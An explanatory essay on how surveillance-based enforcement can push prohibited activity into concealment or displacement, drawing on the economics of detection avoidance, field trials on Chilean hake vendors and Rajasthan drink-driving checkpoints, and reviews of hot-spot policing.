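# How surveillance-heavy enforcement can drive a prohibited activity underground

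## What it means for an activity to go underground

Surveillance-heavy enforcement upholds a ban or limit mainly by watching people. Its tools include patrols, inspections, scanners, financial reporting and satellite images. The monitor is the police force, inspectorate, state or international body that watches and acts on what it finds. An evader is a person, firm or state that continues the prohibited activity and tries to avoid detection. Drug policing, police action against online crime and arms control all depend on this kind of enforcement, as do more recent proposals to regulate artificial intelligence by tracking specialised chips and very large training runs. A common objection in all these fields is that more surveillance will drive the activity underground.

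The phrase "go underground" conflates several responses to a crackdown. Some people stop. Others switch to another place, time, method or product, which criminologists call displacement. Others conceal the activity, giving up money, time or convenience to lower the chance that the monitor finds them. An activity goes underground when concealment makes up a large part of the response, so that the activity persists while the monitor finds a smaller share of it. One person can combine these responses. For example, a smuggler who switches to a smaller port has displaced his activity, and if that port has no scanner, he has also concealed it.

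People understandably confuse these outcomes because each can lead to fewer arrests or seizures in the monitored area.

### Why case counts mislead

The number of cases that a monitor finds equals the amount of activity multiplied by the detection rate, meaning the share of the activity that the monitor finds:

cases found = amount of activity × detection rate

The number of detected cases equals the number of acts times the detection rate. This is true by definition, however people behave. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), the founding paper of the modern economics of law enforcement, uses a version of it as a rough measure of what police and courts produce: convictions equal the number of offences times the probability of conviction. But a monitor usually knows only the number of cases. A hundred cases may come from a thousand acts at a detection rate of 10%, or from two thousand acts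 at 5%. When the count falls, the monitor can't tell from the count alone whether the activity has shrunk or a smaller share of it is being detected.

The port of Antwerp shows how hard it is to tell whether a prohibited activity has declined or is being detected less often. Belgian customs seized over 120 tonnes of cocaine there in 2023, 44 tonnes in 2024 and 55 tonnes in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Amount of cocaine seized in Antwerp last year falls below record figures* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Drop in cocaine seizures but more cannabis found at Belgian ports* (2026) gives 5.4 tonnes for Antwerp and Zeebrugge together in the first half of 2026, against 16.7 tonnes in the same months of 2025. This fall of two-thirds could mean that two-thirds less cocaine passed through the ports, or that the traffic had not changed and customs caught a third of the share they used to catch.

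Informed people support both readings. In *Kokain in Antwerpen* (2026), a report by the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, the organised-crime scholar Anna Sergi sees real improvement in enforcement, and the port authorities point to new scanners, which they used to examine more than 72,000 high-risk containers in a year. The report also describes traffickers sending smaller loads and using new routes through West Africa. Belgian customs itself warns against taking the lower figure as proof of less trafficking.

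Evidence from outside the monitor's own records is more useful. Mail.ru's *Европол увидел «эффект водяного матраса» в борьбе ЕС с кокаином* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, cites falling street prices, rising purity and an increase of more than a fifth in cocaine residues in the wastewater of European cities in the past year. If cocaine had become scarce, prices should have risen and residues fallen. The figures are therefore strong evidence that Europe's traffickers have not stopped. But they don't show whether traffickers moved elsewhere or hid their activity, because they measure consumption across the continent, not traffic through one port.

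Rising counts can also be misleading. According to Mail.ru, the European centre that coordinates maritime drug interception reported that a record 92 tonnes of cocaine were seized from fast boats in 2025, and estimated that about 700 tonnes got past, 40% more than the year before. If that estimate is roughly right, only about 12% of the cocaine was seized. The amount that gets past matters more than the amount seized, though estimates of it are inherently uncertain.

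### The basic model of deterrence

Becker's model treats crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write *Y* for the income from the offence, *p* for the probability of conviction, *f* for the punishment expressed in money and *U* for the person's utility function. The expected utility of the offence is then

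*EU* = *p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

A person who neither likes nor dislikes risk offends if the gain over their best lawful alternative exceeds *p* times *f*. A rise in either *p* or *f* therefore lowers the number of offences.

If only the product of *p* and *f* matters, a 10% chance of losing 200 deters as well as a 1% chance of losing 2,000. Catching people takes officers, judges and equipment, whereas a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few people and impose enormous fines on them. Becker limited this argument to offenders who are neutral or averse to risk. But the American data he cited on major felonies suggested that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment, which in his framework means that they like risk.

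In this model, the probability of conviction depends on the monitor's spending and the volume of offences. The offender considers this probability when deciding whether to act, but does nothing to change it. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, objected that this leaves out half of law enforcement. He argued that legal theory focuses too much on how investigators uncover evidence and too little on how violators conceal it.

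### Hiding as a choice

*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Arun Malik, 1990) presents a formal model in which offenders can spend resources to reduce their chance of capture. As a result, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. The reason, according to *Crime and punishment* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013), is that a fine is no longer a costless transfer once offenders spend resources to avoid it.

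Heavier penalties raise spending on concealment because they make concealment more valuable. Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of capture by five percentage points. That reduction is worth 10 when the penalty is 200 and 50 when it is 1,000. If the precaution costs 30, a sensible offender takes it only when the penalty is 1,000, even though neither the precaution nor the monitor has changed. Sanchirico calls this the "detection avoidance principle": a sanction, such as a longer sentence for securities fraud, discourages the violation but also encourages those who still commit it to put more into escaping detection.

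Concealment can be expensive, mostly because of the work it takes rather than the equipment. Sanchirico collects examples from American business. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen cut costs in 2000 by dismissing some of the staff who handled its shredding, and by the following June its accountants on the Enron account still had documents that company policy had marked for destruction long before. The chip maker Rambus allegedly held an annual "shred day" and on at least one occasion provided pizza, beer and champagne. A firm that avoids creating evidence loses time, since people who write nothing down forget what they agreed and have to redo their work.

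The costs of concealment also deter, because a dollar spent on avoiding a penalty hurts the evader about as much as a dollar of penalty. But as Sanchirico points out, these costs cannot make up for the lower detection rate for a rational evader, who would not pay for concealment that cost more than it saved. The option to hide must therefore lower the total burden the evader expects to bear. A small further rise in the penalty still deters, because the evader has already spent on concealment up to the point where another dollar saves exactly a dollar, and so has no cheap way left to absorb the increase.

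Punishing concealment increases the expected penalty for the original offence and so helps deter it. Sanchirico thinks it is a weak way to reduce concealment itself, because a penalty for destroying documents, for example, also gives people a reason to hide that they destroyed them. To discourage concealment at every level, a legislature would have to punish the cover-up more than the crime, and the cover-up of the cover-up more than that, and no court could reliably tell the levels apart.

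### A worked example

A thousand people each have one opportunity to do something prohibited. Their gains from it are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the penalty for being caught is 200. Everyone knows the odds, and nobody cares about risk for its own sake. The monitor catches 10% of those who act openly and 5% of those who hide, but hiding reduces a person's gain by 30.

An open act carries a 10% chance of a penalty of 200, for an expected cost of 20. A hidden act carries only a 5% chance of that penalty, but hiding costs 30, which brings the total to 40. Everyone who acts therefore does so openly, and the 800 people whose gain exceeds 20 choose to act. The monitor catches 80 of them.

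Now the monitor raises the detection rate for open acts to 40%. The expected cost of an open act increases to 80, while that of a hidden act stays at 40. The 600 people whose gain exceeds 40 still act, but all of them now hide, and the monitor catches 5% of them, or 30 people.

| | People who act | Method | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | 800 | open | 80 | 10% |
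| After it, with hiding available | 600 | hidden | 30 | 5% |
| After it, if nobody could hide | 200 | open | 80 | 40% |

The activity fell by a quarter and the detection rate by half, so the number of cases fell by five-eighths. A monitor that measured the activity by the number of cases would report a fall two and a half times as large as the real one.

The bottom row of the table shows what Becker's model would predict if no hidden method were available. Only the 200 people with gains above 80 would still act, and the monitor would catch 40% of them, or 80 cases. That is the same number as before the crackdown, even though three-quarters of the activity has stopped. When a hidden method is available, the crackdown stops less of the activity, but recorded cases drop sharply.

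As the open detection rate rises gradually from 10% to 20%, people with small gains drop out. At 20%, an open act costs 40, the same as a hidden one, and 600 people still act. If they are all acting openly, the monitor catches 120 of them. Any further increase sends all 600 into hiding and deters nobody else, because a hidden act still costs 40. The money spent on raising the rate from 20% to 40% therefore doesn't reduce the activity, and the number of cases falls from 120 to 30.

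If the penalty instead rises from 200 to 800 while detection stays at its original rates, an open act costs 80 and a hidden one 70. People therefore hide, but only the 300 with gains above 70 still act, and the monitor catches 15 of them. Spending on concealment rises from nothing to 9,000, as Sanchirico's principle implies. The activity still falls much further than under the crackdown, because the higher penalty applies to hidden acts too, while the extra monitoring affected only open ones.

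The example simplifies by making hiding equally burdensome for everyone, so everyone switches at once. If the burden varied, some people would hide while others risked acting openly, which is closer to what Langlais (2007) describes in *Too much or not enough crimes?*. He studies criminals who shelter their illegal gains in case of arrest, and finds that the law separates people who abstain from those who offend, and then offenders who take such precautions from those who don't. Real evaders also have to find out what the monitor can see, which field experiments have examined. Some would move instead of hiding, and this displacement can take several forms.

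### When to expect this result

Whether a ban drives an activity underground depends on conditions that may not hold, so it helps to check each one before predicting that outcome.

An activity goes underground only if some people still find it worth doing in hiding. In the example, hiding carries a burden of 40, and 600 of the thousand people value the activity at more than that. If gains had ranged only from 0 to 40, half of the thousand would have acted before the crackdown and nobody after it. People will mostly stop a prohibited activity that they can easily give up or replace.

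Evaders also need a way to hide at a cost they can bear. With hiding at 30, the crackdown pushes everyone into it. If hiding cost more than 70, a hidden act would cost more than an open one, which costs 80, and the crackdown would cut the activity to 200 people, all acting openly. The full cost of hiding includes lost convenience, slower work and partners who can no longer be trusted, and it varies enormously between activities.

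Lastly, the added monitoring must not reach the hidden method. In the example, the crackdown quadrupled the detection rate for open acts but left the rate for hidden acts at 5%. Enforcement designed to raise the risk of detection for hidden acts as well gives people less reason to hide.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The warning that enforcement will drive an activity underground can mean two things. The weak claim is that the remaining activity becomes harder to find. The strong claim is that enforcement increases total harm. People often use evidence for the weak claim to support the strong one, and the worked example shows why that is a mistake. The detection rate halves in the example, so the weak claim is true. But 200 fewer people act, and the number who act without being caught falls from 720 to 570. If each act does the same harm as before, the crackdown has reduced the harm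 from the activity.

For the strong claim to hold, something further has to happen, and one possibility is that people commit more offences. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show that where avoidance is possible, more punishment or enforcement may fail to deter crime and may even increase it. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extends Malik's model and finds that more repressive policies can lead to fewer arrests while offenders commit more crimes, which would make arrest figures a misleading measure of policy. Langlais adds that society may still be closer to the ideal number of crimes, since the best policy in his model can deter too much. This is possible because this literature, following Becker, subtracts the offender's gain from the harm.

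A small change to the example shows one way offences can increase. Suppose the 30 buys a hidden method that works for any number of acts, and a person has three opportunities, worth 50, 50 and 15. Before the crackdown, she acts openly at an expected cost of 20 per act, so she takes only the two better opportunities and comes out 60 ahead. Hiding would have left her only 55 ahead. The crackdown rules out acting openly, so she pays the 30. Each act now costs her only 10 in expected penalties, so the opportunity worth 15 is now worth taking, and she commits three offences instead of two. A hidden method with a high upfront cost and a low cost per act favours people who offend often.

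The offences may also become more serious. Jensen and colleagues model a group whose members commit a crime together and can each inform on the others in return for a reduced punishment. If the fine rises by the same amount for every level of seriousness, membership becomes less attractive, so the group has to invest in concealment to keep its members from informing. This lowers the chance of detection, which makes a more serious crime more profitable, and the group commits one. Applied to price-fixing cartels, the model implies that higher fines can lead to higher overcharges. The effect reverses if the fine rises more steeply with the seriousness of the crime, and it is less likely if offenders keep their profits after detection. In the cartel case, it arises only where the authorities run a leniency programme for firms that confess.

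These results all show what can happen under stated assumptions. They do not measure how often it happens, so they are not evidence that crackdowns usually backfire.

Total harm can also rise while offences fall if hiding makes each offence more harmful, for instance because people who fear discovery do not call for help when something goes wrong. In the example, where acts fall from 800 to 600, the total rises only if each hidden act does over a third more harm than an open one. Whether it does depends on the activity.

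Sanchirico counts the concealment itself as pure waste. The 600 people who hide spend 18,000 in total, and the crackdown prevents 200 acts, so concealment costs 90 per act prevented. If the penalty is a fine, the crackdown is worthwhile only if each act does more than 90 of harm, leaving aside the monitor's own costs and the gains that people give up. The calculation is less clear for prison. Becker notes that imprisonment costs society more than it costs the prisoner, since others pay for the guards and buildings, so concealment that keeps people out of prison also saves some money. Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that avoidance can be socially desirable, and that where prison is the only punishment, the sentence should still be as long as possible.

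## How enforcement shows evaders what the monitor can see

In the worked example, everyone knows how likely the monitor is to catch them. Real evaders have to work this out, and they get much of their information from enforcement.

Evaders learn what the monitor can see most directly through repeated visits. A shopkeeper who watches an inspection sees where the inspectors look, how long they stay and which excuses they accept. After several inspections, the shopkeeper can tell which of these are habits and which happened by chance. If the visits follow a schedule, the shopkeeper also learns when no inspector will come.

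Court cases can also reveal methods, because prosecutors often have to explain how investigators obtained their evidence, and the defendant's associates can listen. States face a similar problem when they base an accusation on secret intelligence. Published rules reveal the monitor's limits, because people can't obey a reporting requirement unless they know what it covers. An authority that demands reports on shipments above a certain size also lets everyone know that it won't hear about smaller ones. Evaders who have faced an inspection can also tell others what they learned.

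The argument that enforcement teaches evasion has four premises:

1. Enforcement has results that evaders can see, such as searches, fines and arrests.
2. These results reveal how the monitor works.
3. Evaders share what they learn.
4. Evaders change their methods faster than the monitor changes its own.

If all four hold, the detection rate falls as enforcement continues. Two large field experiments test parts of this argument, one on fish vendors in Chile and one on drunk drivers in India.

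### Illegal hake in Chilean markets

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Hake is the fish that low- and middle-income Chileans eat most, and overfishing has severely depleted it. Fishermen catch it at night from hundreds of scattered coastal villages, so the national fish service, Sernapesca, chose to police the open-air markets where vendors sell it. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a trial in which Sernapesca let researchers randomize where and when inspectors went during the September 2015 ban.

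The vendors travel in groups, called circuits, and set up in different neighbourhoods on fixed days of the week. The trial covered 106 circuits in central Chile, outside the city of Santiago. The researchers assigned 83 of them to inspections and 23 to none. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers scheduled predictable visits for 39 of the 83 circuits, such as the same mornings every week, and varied the days for the other 44. They scheduled one visit a week for 49 circuits and more, typically two, for the other 34. The inspectors followed their usual search routine and didn't know about the study.

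To find out what vendors were really selling, the researchers sent 29 surveyors to pose as shoppers. The surveyors, mostly women between 40 and 50 like the typical customer, made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake even when none was on display. They recorded whether they could buy hake but not how much a stall sold, because an ordinary shopper wouldn't ask about that.

Inspections reduced open sales. The share of stalls displaying fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points more in circuits with inspections than in circuits with no intervention. But when the researchers also counted hake that vendors hid or passed off as old stock, the difference shrank to 13 points and was no longer statistically significant.

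Vendors had found two ways around the inspections. Some kept hake in a cooler behind their price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed it dated from August, before the ban. The law prohibited frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine a vendor who made this claim. Vendors had to learn this from what inspectors let pass, because it wasn't in the published rule. Many admitted to the shoppers that their "frozen" hake was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake.

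After inspections began, 7.2% of vendors in the inspected circuits sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. The shoppers found neither in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one. The tricks became more common during the month. By the end, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit virtually all of them were. These percentages come from a small number of stalls.

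Inspectors found hake in 11% of the stalls they searched, about a third of the rate the shoppers found. Vendors' tricks may not explain the whole gap, since the shoppers could not see bribes and inspectors may not have recorded everything.

### Predictable visits, frequent visits and informed customers

The effect of inspections depended heavily on their timing. Negative numbers in the table mean hake became harder to buy than in the comparison markets, on the measure that includes hidden and "frozen" fish. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak report.

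| | Change in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Approximate range | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable inspections | −19 | −38 to −1 | $4.51 |
| Predictable inspections | −6 | −22 to +10 | $13.11 |
| One visit a week | −16 | −34 to +1 | $4.13 |
| More than one visit a week | −7 | −26 to +12 | $17.79 |
| Consumer campaign alone | −13 | −28 to +1 | $4.98 |

The evidence that unpredictability matters is fairly good. If the schedule made no difference, a gap this large between predictable and unpredictable inspections would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. Vendors also sold more on days and in markets where they had not met an inspector. This is only tentative evidence that they learned the schedule, because Sernapesca chose which markets within a circuit to visit, partly for convenience.

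The result on frequency is more surprising and much less certain. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain it with a model in which each visit teaches a vendor two things: that inspectors are active, and how to get past them. Write *v* for the gain from selling, *f* for the fine, *q* for the vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit, *g* for the chance that hiding works during a visit and *c* for the cost of hiding. The vendor's expected gain is then

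open sale: *v* − *q* · *f*

hidden sale: *v* − *q* · (1 − *g*) · *f* − *c*

The vendor chooses the better option, or doesn't sell if both are negative. Frequent visits raise *q*, which discourages sales, but they also raise *g*.

Suppose the fine is 200, hiding the fish costs 10 and a sale brings in 50. After a couple of visits, a vendor puts the chance of another at 30% and knows no reliable way to hide the fish. An open sale would cost 60 in expected fines, so the vendor stops selling. After several more visits, the vendor puts the chance at 40% but has learned to hide the fish well enough to escape a fine in 60% of visits. A hidden sale now costs 42, made up of 32 in expected fines and 10 for hiding, so the vendor starts selling again.

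In the model, this setback for the monitor is temporary. Vendors never learn to hide perfectly, and once they have learned all they can, more frequent visits deter more. In a simulation of 30 periods, frequent inspection does worse only between about periods 12 and 24. Any case for holding back inspections therefore applies mainly to short campaigns like a one-month ban.

The trial itself only weakly supports monitoring less often. If frequency made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the two frequencies would arise by chance 28% of the time. The abstracts of *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) and the 2019 draft of *Slippery Fish* say that frequent monitoring "backfires". The 2022 abstract says only that it is less effective, though the text still says that it backfired. The abstracts mention a model of learning only from the 2021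 draft onwards, and the researchers had not specified their tests of it in advance.

Sernapesca also ran a consumer campaign, using letters, flyers and posters to ask residents to respect the ban. In circuits that had only the campaign, the shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake. Vendors could evade inspections by hiding fish, but they had no reason to hide it from customers who had decided not to buy it. Adding inspections to the campaign produced no clear further reduction. According to the 2018 and 2019 abstracts, the campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best monitoring. Later abstracts omit this figure, although the 2022 estimates of 13 and 19 points imply almost the same ratio.

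### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Unlike fish vendors, who can hide what they sell, drunk drivers can do little to hide their drinking once they reach a checkpoint, so they mainly need to know where the police are. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) tested how drivers respond to a crackdown in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where the police had almost never checked for drunk driving. At police stations outside the crackdown, surveyors saw a checkpoint on only seven of 925 nights.

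The trial began with a pilot at 40 police stations in 2010 and expanded to 183 stations in 2011. Researchers randomly selected 123 of the 183 for checkpoints and left the rest for comparison, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported both this trial and the Chilean one. Police chiefs first ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the best place, where possible on the best day of the week, while others rotated among all three on random days. Stations held one, two or three checkpoints a week, always between 7 and 10 p.m., for one to three months.

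Across all stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% during the crackdown and the 90 days after it. Rotating checkpoints accounted for most of this drop, reducing night accidents by 35% and night deaths by 36%. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which Banerjee and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically clear for accidents but not for deaths, which are rarer.

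The abstracts of the 2019 and 2024 drafts attribute the 17% and 25% figures to rotating checkpoints alone. Banerjee's 2017 registration of the trial does the same, for a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it. But the detailed results in the 2024 draft attribute these figures to fixed and rotating checkpoints combined, so those results are the better guide to what each strategy achieved.

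Arrests also suggest that drivers learned where the checkpoints were. At fixed sites, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night where they held checkpoints more often, but this pattern did not appear at rotating sites. The gap in arrests between rotating and fixed sites also widened over the weeks. Accidents did not clearly fall along with arrests at fixed sites, as they should have if the checkpoints had simply persuaded people to stop driving drunk. This suggests that many drivers avoided the checkpoints and kept driving drunk.

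A final round of checks after the crackdown complicates this account. The police held one checkpoint on the second-best road in each area. Where earlier checkpoints had rotated, the police caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in the comparison areas. Where all earlier checkpoints had been on the best road, they still caught 32% fewer, even though they had never checked the second road. Drivers had apparently seen the police on one road and concluded that the other was risky too. This effect wore off after about 39 days. Only 60% of stations carried out the final check, though Banerjee and colleagues found no sign that this skewed the comparison.

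More frequent checkpoints do not seem to have backfired in Rajasthan. Accidents fell more at stations with more frequent checks, although the estimates are too imprecise to show how much frequency matters. One plausible reason for the contrast with Chile is that vendors can learn from each inspection how to pass the next one, while knowing how a breath test works does little to help a drunk driver.

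### How well the four premises hold

The trials support the premise that evaders see and react to enforcement, but enforcement has to be visible to deter them, because people who don't know about a crackdown have no reason to stop. This is the best objection to treating visible results as a weakness. Banerjee and colleagues used their data to simulate better campaigns and found that the right amount of visibility depends on what drivers already believe. Given what Rajasthan's drivers believed at the start, a 100-day campaign would have worked best, because the police had to convince them that checks could happen on any road. If drivers had already understood how the police run crackdowns, 20 days would have been enough, with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road to show that a crackdown had begun.

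Evaders learn more about a monitor's methods from its results when they can observe more of the process. Chilean vendors watched the searches and learned that inspectors accepted the story about frozen fish. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also cite research on Ecuador, where the tax authority obtained better information on firms' revenues. The firms raised their reported costs to match and paid the same tax as before. But a fine or an arrest often leaves its cause unclear, and evaders can draw the wrong conclusion. Enforcement is stronger for as long as they overestimate the monitor's reach, as the drivers did when they avoided a second road that the police had never checked.

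Evidence on whether evaders share what they learn is mixed. In Chile, 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one hid or froze their hake, compared with none farther away. The nearby vendors had probably heard about the tricks, or at least about the inspections. In Rajasthan, Banerjee and colleagues expected arrests to drop sharply in the days after a checkpoint if drivers were warning each other, but they found no such drop. Evaders may also have reason to keep quiet, since a competitor could profit from a useful trick and an informer could pass it to the police.

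Arrests can also remove the people who know most before they teach anyone else. Neither trial tests this, because almost everyone who learned something from enforcement remained free to use it. The vendors paid a fine and could return to their stalls, and a driver could get his vehicle back within a day. Long prison sentences would stop some people from using or sharing what they had learned, but they would also change who remains active, and this selection matters greatly in the drug trade.

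The claim that evaders change faster than the monitor is the hardest to test with these experiments, because the researchers set the inspection and checkpoint schedules in advance. Vendors could adapt from week to week, while inspectors kept to their routine. An inspectorate free to respond could have told its staff to open coolers and treat all hake on ice as illegal.

Monitors also learn, though often slowly. According to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, Sernapesca used the trial's findings to make its inspections less predictable and concentrate them on the most important markets. But because the ban lasts one month a year, Sernapesca may have to wait until the next September to apply what it learned in the last. The government also chose to expand the consumer campaign, partly because it expected vendors to find further ways around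 inspections. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a case from India that supports this concern. A scheme to penalise negligent nurses worked at first, but health officials found ways to undermine it, and within 18 months it had no effect.

### Organised groups and states

The trials show that ordinary people can learn from enforcement within weeks, and that unpredictable enforcement makes this learning less useful. How far this applies to a smuggling network or a government is much less clear, because the vendors and drivers mostly acted for themselves, with modest sums at stake and no staff assigned to study the monitor.

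An organised group could learn faster. It can collect reports from many members, pay insiders for information, and risk a small shipment to see whether anyone stops it. A state can add its own intelligence service. But organisation also creates weaknesses that a fish vendor doesn't have. More people know about the activity and could inform on it, and a large facility is much harder to move or redesign than a cooler of fish. The trials don't show which effect is stronger.

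The studies in Chile and Rajasthan also relied on measurements that are rarely available for organised or state evaders. In Chile, the researchers could send someone to ask for the fish, and in Rajasthan they could count road accidents whether or not the police caught anyone. Researchers have no comparable way to check for a secret weapons programme.

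## Whether enforcement moves an activity or reduces it

Criminologists studying responses to crackdowns have mostly measured whether crime moves to nearby streets, and they usually find that it doesn't. Their studies are the best evidence against the view that enforcement merely moves crime around, but they mostly concern crimes that the police can see fairly well. Studies of taxes, forests and offshore banking provide better evidence on hidden activity, because researchers in those areas have sometimes measured what the monitoring missed.

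### Kinds of displacement

Suppose the police start patrolling a square where a man robs people. He may move to a nearby park, which is displacement by place, or wait until the patrol goes home, which is displacement by time. He may change his method and pick pockets instead of threatening people, or change his target from tourists to delivery drivers. If the police arrest him, someone else may take over the square, which is displacement by actor. This kind matters most in illegal markets, where the customers remain after a seller is gone.

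None of these changes necessarily puts the activity underground. A drug dealer who moves two streets away and sells in the open is as easy to find as before, once the police send someone to the new street. If he sells from a friend's flat instead, the police will find a smaller share of his sales, even if they know the neighbourhood well. They need a new source of information to find the sales in the flat.

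Crime can also fall in places that the police never targeted. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, call this the reverse of displacement and trace it to two mistakes. Offenders don't know how far the extra risk extends, so they avoid places where it hasn't changed, and they exaggerate how far the rewards have fallen relative to the effort. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American centre that collects research on crime prevention, gives the example of a public housing estate in Kirkholt, where some houses received extra protection and burglaries fell across the whole estate. The drivers in Rajasthan made the first kind of mistake when they avoided a road that the police had never checked.

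### What the policing studies found

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 gave some information about displacement or diffusion of benefits, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Two reviewers independently judged the 574 observations in these evaluations, and 26% were consistent with displacement and 27% with diffusion. Where crime moved, the amount was usually smaller than the amount prevented. The Center advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide, since a result "consistent with" displacement may have other causes.

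The evidence on policing itself is more favourable. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on the few corners, blocks or buildings where much of a city's crime happens. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Braga and colleagues could also calculate the effect on surrounding areas in 40 tests.

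| | Evidence reviewed | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerette and Bowers | 574 observations | 26% | 27% |
| Braga and colleagues | 40 tests | 11 tests (27.5%) | 29 tests (72.5%) |

The two rows use different standards. Guerette and Bowers had a third category for observations that showed neither effect, whereas Braga and colleagues classified every test as one effect or the other according to its estimate, however small. Most of the 11 tests in their displacement column are therefore weak evidence that crime moved. Only one, a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement, and those patrols still prevented more violent crime than they displaced.

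On a standard statistical scale, where 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect, the average benefit was 0.132 in the hot spots and 0.086 in the surrounding areas. *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime* (2026) argues that this scale is misleading for studies of places. Its re-analysis puts the reduction in crime at 16%, which most police chiefs would consider worthwhile.

Publication bias probably inflates the estimates somewhat. The average effect was 0.200 in journal studies, compared with 0.060 in reports, theses and other work outside journals. Braga and colleagues estimated that correcting for missing studies would lower the overall figure from 0.132 to 0.103. Braga discloses that he has run successful trials of hot-spot policing and might be uncomfortable contradicting them.

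The most important exception is a trial in Bogotá, Colombia, which covered 1,919 street segments and assigned 756 of them to extra policing, better municipal services or both. According to Braga and colleagues, the results suggest that intensive policing pushed more property crime into nearby streets than it prevented on the targeted ones. The results for violent crime were mixed. Braga and colleagues doubt the trial's findings, partly because treated and untreated segments lay next to each other, so the policing may have affected both. They also criticise the trial for counting some robberies as property crime. These criticisms are reasonable, but a trial of this size can detect small increases across many streets that a study of a few dozen hot spots would miss.

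Researchers have looked for other kinds of displacement less often. In St. Louis, they checked whether patrols against gun violence led to more assaults without guns, or to more violence when the patrols were off duty, and found neither. In Newark, extra patrols reduced violence overall, including on nearby blocks and at other hours, but some robberies appear to have moved to those blocks and hours. A study in Washington, D.C. followed repeat offenders and found little sign that they had moved elsewhere.

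These results make it hard to defend the claim that street crime always moves when the police arrive. Moving takes effort, because an offender has to find a new place with victims or customers and learn its risks. Many crimes also depend on an opportunity that doesn't exist nearby.

### What police records miss

Police records are a poor guide to two kinds of displacement: crime that moves far away and crime that goes out of sight.

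Most of the 40 tests looked only at the area immediately around a hot spot, often one or two blocks. Crimes by an offender who moved across the city would not appear in the results, and if many offenders scattered, each district might gain too few crimes to notice. In a Dallas trial, crime fell by 21% in the targeted hot spots but did not change significantly in the police beats that contained them. Crime may have moved within the beats, or the hot spots may have been too small a part of them for the reduction to show. *More than meets the eye* (2025) notes that researchers have yet to establish whether success in hot spots reduces crime across a whole city.

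Hidden crime is a bigger problem for this question. Braga and colleagues list as a limitation that the results they combined came only from official records, not from surveys asking people whether they had been victims. This matters less for robbery or burglary, because the victim usually knows about the crime and can report it wherever it happened. A burglary that moves three streets away still has a good chance of entering the records. But nobody involved in a drug sale has a reason to call the police, so a sale that moves indoors can disappear from the records even if nobody has stopped buying or selling.

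The review's largest average effect, 0.244, was for drug offences, where this objection is also strongest. Some of that effect may still be real, since street dealing depends heavily on particular locations.

A common measure of displacement, the weighted displacement quotient, shows how the error arises. Let *A* be the number of crimes in the targeted area, *B* the number in a buffer zone around it and *C* the number in a comparison area. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the crackdown:

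*WDQ* = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

Dividing by *C* removes changes that affected the whole city. If crime fell in the targeted area, a positive result means it fell in the buffer zone too. A result between 0 and −1 means some crime moved, but less than the crackdown prevented. A result below −1 means crime rose more in the buffer zone than it fell in the targeted area.

Suppose the police record 100 drug sales in the targeted area before a crackdown and 60 after it. Recorded sales rise from 200 to 210 in the buffer zone and stay at 1,000 in the comparison area. The quotient is 0.01 divided by −0.04, or −0.25, which suggests that a quarter of the lost sales moved to the buffer zone. Now suppose that another 20 sales moved into flats in the buffer zone and the police recorded none of them. Then 30 of the 40 lost sales were displaced, and 20 of those 30 were also concealed.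 The true quotient is −0.75, but the police still calculate −0.25.

Evaluators used this quotient in Camden, New Jersey, where police concentrated patrols in one area for seven weeks. They found that the benefits for violent crime, burglary and drug crime spread to nearby blocks, while vehicle crime moved there. The results for violent crime and burglary are easier to trust than the result for drug crime, because violent crime and burglary have victims who can report them.

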